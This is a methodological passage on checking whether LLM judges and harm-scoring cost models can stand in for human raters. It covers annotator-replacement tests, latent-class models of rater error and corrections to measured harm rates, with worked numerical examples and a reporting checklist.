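The judge ranked responses much as the authors did. Its rank correlation with two of the authors averaged 0.831, compared with 0.822 for the held-out third author. But it scored the advice conversations 0.8 points too low on a five-point scale and the therapy conversations 0.4 points too low. A constant offset would cancel out when comparing two groups of responses, as the authors argue, but this offset was larger for advice, where the responses were also more harmful. If the offset grows with harm, it won't cancel, and the judge's scores will understate changes in harm. The study had only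 50 responses of each type, too few to tell whether this happens.

#### Tests for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the held-out comparison into a formal test that needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. For each item, the test gives a win to the model or the held-out rater, whichever matches the remaining raters more closely, or to both if they tie. The model beats that rater if its win rate is significantly above the rater's win rate minus a small margin, which allows for the higher cost of human ratings. The model passes if it beats at least half the raters.

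This test can go wrong when harm is rare. Suppose three of the imaginary raters label a policy with a 2% harm rate, and the model being tested is a program that calls every response harmless. The program agrees with the other two raters more than the held-out rater does on 2.8% of responses and less on only 1.2%, because most of the raters' harmful labels are false alarms. The program and the held-out rater tie on the rest, so the program would tend to pass even though it identifies no harmful responses. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for imbalanced labels, which a developer would need when testing a cost model on a well-trained policy.

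A newer test, from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this failure. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement doesn't increase disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, by more than about 10%. For the program that calls everything harmless, alpha would drop from about 0.30 to 0.14, more than twice the permitted drop. The test also works when different people rated different items.

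Omar and colleagues applied the test to the 350 chatbot conversations, where human alpha was only 0.20. Four language models passed with their best prompts. When the researchers ran the test separately in 13 demographic groups of raters, of the four, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, which the pooled result did not show.

The permitted loss grows as human agreement falls. A model could in principle pass while lowering alpha from 0.20 to nearly 0.12. In simulations, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. They also warn that the test can't detect errors that the model and the raters share. Both tests can show that a model is about as good as a typical rater, but they don't estimate the true gap.

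### Estimating each rater's errors

When several people have rated the same responses, a latent-class model can use their patterns of agreement to estimate both the raters' error rates and the true labels, which are "latent" because nobody observes them. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979, for combining several doctors' assessments of the same patients.

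With safe/unsafe labels, the method works like this:

1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at each response's true label.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate the rater's sensitivity and specificity, and count the share of responses that seem harmful.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each response is harmful.
4. Estimate the error rates and the harm rate again, this time counting a response with a probability of 0.8 as 0.8 of a harmful response and 0.2 of a harmless one.
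5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The calculation in step 3 gives more weight to better raters. Suppose that 20% of responses are harmful and that rater A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. Raters B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.90. If A marks a response harmful and the other two mark it harmless, the probability that it is harmful is

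$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.8 \times 0.02 \times 0.9 \times 0.9} = 0.79$$

A majority vote would label the response harmless, but under the latent-class model it is probably harmful, because B and C miss half of all harmful responses while A rarely flags a harmless one.

#### Keeping the probabilities

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to score AI systems. It keeps each probability instead of converting it into a final label. The response in the example would add 0.79 to the count of harmful responses, so a close call can't change a system's score by a whole response. The method is mainly meant to produce a ranking of systems that stays the same when some raters drop out.

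In simulations with known answers, a version of Dawid and Skene's method that picks the most likely label had the smallest errors. STABLEVAL came second and majority voting last. On MT-Bench, where experts judged six chatbots' answers and pairs of raters agreed only 53% of the time, STABLEVAL gave the most stable ranking. It made no difference on a dataset about abuse in conversations, where raters mostly agreed, and its scores varied slightly more than those from majority voting on a small medical dataset.

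The perfect stability on the abuse dataset is weak evidence for any method, because the dataset compares only two systems, which can be ranked in only two ways. A stable ranking can also be wrong if every rater makes the same mistakes.

#### What the model has to assume

To estimate a true gap, a developer can enter the cost model as an additional rater. The latent-class model then estimates the cost model's sensitivity and specificity in the same way as a person's. This only works under several assumptions:

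- Each response has one true label under the stated definition.
- Each rater has the same error rates on every harmful response and the same error rates on every harmless one. If training changes how hard harmful responses are to recognise, the developer needs separate estimates for each policy.
- Most raters are better than chance. Otherwise the method can't tell the correct labels from their exact opposites.
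- Once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistake says nothing about whether another rater, or the cost model, also made one.

The statistical model also needs enough raters. Two raters can produce four combinations of safe/unsafe labels, whose shares must add up to 100%, which leaves three independent numbers. The unknowns are the harm rate and two error rates per rater, five in total, so there is no unique answer. Three raters give seven numbers for seven unknowns. The model can then usually fit the data perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that its assumptions hold. Four raters give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves some room to check the assumptions. A cost model counts as one rater, so comparing it with human raters requires at least three people.

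The independence assumption is the one most likely to fail. Hard responses cause several raters to err at once, and so can a shared guideline. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases or social influence could violate the assumption in their own method.

In the earlier case, a cost model and every rater mislabel the same 80 of 1,000 responses, and each makes another 20 mistakes independently, so any two of them disagree on 3.9% of responses. A latent-class model that assumes independent errors at a rate $e$ predicts disagreement of $2e(1-e)$, and matching 3.9% gives $e$ = 2%. The true error rate is 10%, but the 80 shared mistakes can't be detected from the labels, so only the slower review described earlier can find them.

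### Correcting a harm rate

If a slower review has measured the raters' sensitivity and specificity, the inverse harm-rate formula can correct their observed rate. It is usable when the review covered the same raters and the same policy's responses, and when the observed rate is clearly higher than the raters' false-alarm rate. The interval also has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. If $p$ is the corrected harm rate, $q$ the observed one and $J$ is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the approximate variance of $p$ is

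$$\frac{\text{Var}(q) + p^2\,\text{Var}(\text{sensitivity}) + (1-p)^2\,\text{Var}(\text{specificity})}{J^2}$$

This assumes that the three estimates come from separate samples. For example, raters flag 12% of 1,000 responses. A review puts their sensitivity at 85%, based on 100 harmful responses, and their specificity at 97%, based on 300 harmless ones. The corrected rate is 11.0%. Its margin of error would be ±2.5 points if the raters' error rates were known exactly, but it is ±3.4 points when the uncertainty in those rates is included.

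For a policy with a true harm rate of 2%, the same review would give a margin of ±2.8 points, larger than the rate itself. Almost none of that margin comes from the sensitivity estimate, because its variance is multiplied by $p^2$, which is tiny when harm is rare. A developer with a well-trained policy can therefore narrow the interval most by reviewing more harmless responses to estimate specificity more precisely. A badly wrong estimate of sensitivity would still shift the corrected rate.

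### What a published comparison should report

Readers need the following information to judge a comparison between a cost model and human ratings, whether it appears in a research paper or in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model:

- the definition of harm and the exact question the raters answered, the cut-off, and any difference from the rules behind the cost model's training labels
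- the number of raters, their relevant expertise, how the developer chose and trained them, and whether any of them also labelled the training data
- what raters could see, including model names, cost-model scores and suggested labels
- how the developer sampled the responses, how many came from each policy, how many were harmful, and what weights it used
- the number of ratings per response and the method for turning them into gold labels, including who settled disputes
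- for each policy, the number of responses with each combination of human and cost-model labels, and the full counts behind any agreement score
- response-level disagreement, the harm-rate gap and the improvement gap, with intervals that allow for the same people having rated many responses
- results before and after any correction, with the source of the estimated error rates and the outcome of any independent check for shared errors
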